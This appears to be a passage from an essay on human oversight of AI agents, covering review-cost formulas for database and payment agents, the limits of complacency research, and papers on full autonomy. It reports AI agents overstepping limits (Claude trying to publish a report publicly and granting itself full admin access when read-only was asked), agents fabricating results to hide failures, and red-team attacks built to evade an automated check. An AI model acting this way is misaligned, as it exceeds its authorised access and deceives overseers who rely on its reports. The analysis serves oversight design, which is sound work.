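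Cutting off an agent's internet access is important because publishing something can't be undone. Anthropic describes a case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

The finished change needs a proper review. If one change in 20 contains a silent error that would cost $10,000 in wrong invoices, and the reviewer catches 39% of such errors, as the programmers in the silent-error experiment did, the review prevents an average loss of $195 per change, while half an hour of the reviewer's time costs $30.

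For a live database, the company first sets up backups, delays permanent deletions and limits how many records one command can change. It also prevents the agent from granting permissions. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

Small, reversible changes can then go ahead, with an audit at the end of the day. For a large change, the agent does a trial run on a copy. Before seeing the result, the person who asked for the change writes down roughly how many records it should affect. If they expected 40 and the trial changed 40,000, they can tell the command is wrong without understanding it. Suppose one large change in 200 would do $50,000 of damage even with the backups. A ten-minute review costs $10 and would save $34 on average if the reviewer caught no more than Anthropic's testers did,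 or $125 if comparing the expected and actual counts raised the catch rate to 50%.

This works only if large changes are rare, since reviewing fifty a day would take over eight hours. At that volume, the company would do better to have the agent make fewer large changes.

Watching is seldom useful here because most database commands finish before anyone can read them. The exception is a long transfer done in batches, with the agent pausing after each one. A person can compare the first few batches with the originals and stop the transfer before most of the records have moved.

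**Payments.** Suppose that one payment in 500 is wrong, and that someone who spends two minutes comparing it with the purchase order and the supplier's bank details catches 40% of the wrong ones. The review costs $2, so it pays for any payment above

$2 / (1/500 × 0.40) = $2,500

If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $7,350. Under this formula, a company with a worse reviewer would review less, which makes sense only if it can't improve the review or find a better safeguard.

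A per-payment threshold is not enough, because the agent may repeat a mistake. If it has the wrong account number for one supplier, it could send 200 payments of $500 without any of them reaching the $2,500 threshold. A daily limit on total payments would reduce the loss, and a hold of a day or two on new account numbers would give the supplier time to object.

The formula from the discussion of complacency gives a rough idea of how often to audit the small payments. If a fault arises about once in 50 days and loses $600 a day until someone finds it, and an audit takes an hour and costs $60, the best interval is

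√(2 × 60 / (0.02 × 600)) ≈ 3.2 days

An auditor who reads only the agent's own records may never find the fault, so the audit should start from the bank statement.

### Where the older research may not apply

Most research on complacency, takeovers and skill is about machines with a fixed job, whereas agents take on open-ended tasks. Passi and Singh point out that a user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal. Its actions can then drift from what the user wanted. Nobody can list all the ways this could happen, so any estimate of p for a new kind of task is partly a guess. Putting a limit on L is easier, because a company can list what an agent's credentials allow even if it can't predict what the agent will try.

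An agent can also argue fluently for a wrong answer, which a faulty gauge can't do. In their 2026 paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experiments with gauges and warning lights may therefore lead us to overestimate how many of an agent's errors people will catch.

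The older research is probably too pessimistic in another respect. When an agent stops to ask about an invoice, the question can usually wait until morning, so the takeover experiments barely apply. They are still relevant when an agent doesn't detect a problem and carries on.

A pilot oversees one autopilot, but one person may be responsible for dozens of agents. If 50 agents each ask two questions an hour, their overseer gets one every 36 seconds on average. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, a risk the cost formula leaves out because it uses only averages. For example, a company might run 1,000 agents that each take one risky action a day, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10,000 loss. If their errors are independent, the company loses about $10,000 a day. If they all fail together, it might lose nothing for nearly three years and then $10 million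 in a day. The average loss is the same, but a small company might not survive the second pattern. Updating the software on a few agents at a time would help, and so would limiting how much all the agents together can spend or delete.

The largest difference may be that agents sometimes conceal their errors. An autopilot can fail silently, but it doesn't produce a false document to hide the failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task fabricated files or supplied unsupported results instead of reporting the problem. They suggest testing for this with impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file. They also recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions.

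In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor advanced AI systems are weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions an incident during the institute's testing in which an AI system did not behave as intended.

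A catch rate measured this year may therefore be wrong next year, for automated checks as well as for people. The rate can also improve. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past Anthropic's automated check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would be likely to do unprompted, so neither figure measures how much the check misses in ordinary use.

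### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

The procedure lets some agents take some actions with no human review. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving agents much more freedom than that. It ranks AI systems on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which of the available functions to use, in what order, and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent, at the fifth level, writes and runs new code.

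They examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, would change from level to level. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against those risks. They favour semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way and people discovered the mistake by comparing warning systems.

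Mitchell and colleagues have a good reason for drawing the line at new code. If developers have written every function an agent can use, they can block the dangerous ones, but an agent that writes its own code may cause harm in a way nobody anticipated. The line still fits the three example agents badly. The coding agent constantly writes and runs new code, but in a sandbox where it can do little harm. The payments agent may use only a few functions written by its developers, which puts it at a lower level, but it can lose far more money. Mitchell and colleagues partly deal with this by defining full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent in a secure sandbox might not count, but then the constraints make the agent acceptable and the levels add little.

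They reached their conclusion about risk by reasoning about published descriptions of agents, without measuring harm at each level. The tester study is evidence against a simple version of that conclusion, since replacing a person's approval with an automated check stopped more dangerous commands. People still decide what the check should block and can turn the agent off, so the study is not evidence against keeping some human control.

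Supporters of full autonomy argue that an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work, would be fully autonomous by its nature and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops such a system, people should always keep some control over it, but they don't show that this would be possible.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position but defines a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. None of the three example agents comes close to meeting this definition, because each works towards a goal that a person set. Someone could therefore accept the paper's objection to full autonomy and still let the coding agent run unattended.

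Other researchers would grade autonomy instead of banning its highest level. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can build a very capable agent that still has to consult its user. They also propose that an independent body certify how autonomously an agent behaves.

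Separating autonomy from capability is useful because people can easily assume that a better model should be given more freedom. The certificates are less convincing. A certificate could accurately record that an agent waits for approval, but not whether its users read what they approve. The same agent could be harmless in one company and dangerous in another that had given it the password to a live database. A certificate would be more informative if it covered the agent together with its permissions and safeguards, though every customer might then need a separate one.

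Anthropic argues that effective oversight depends on people being "in a position to intervene when it matters". It advises regulators not to require approval of every action, which it thinks would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when customers interrupt them less, but the evidence from approval prompts mostly supports its position.

Its data also suggest that carefully reviewing the riskiest actions is practical. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through its programming interface, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing just those would mean checking one action in 125, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The estimate has limits, since an AI model classified each action separately, and a series of reversible steps can add up to something that nobody can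 undo.

Being in a position to intervene requires more than a stop button on the screen. A company can test whether its overseers meet this standard by having an agent start a harmful change in a copy of the real system, without warning the overseer, and counting how many records the agent alters before somebody stops it.
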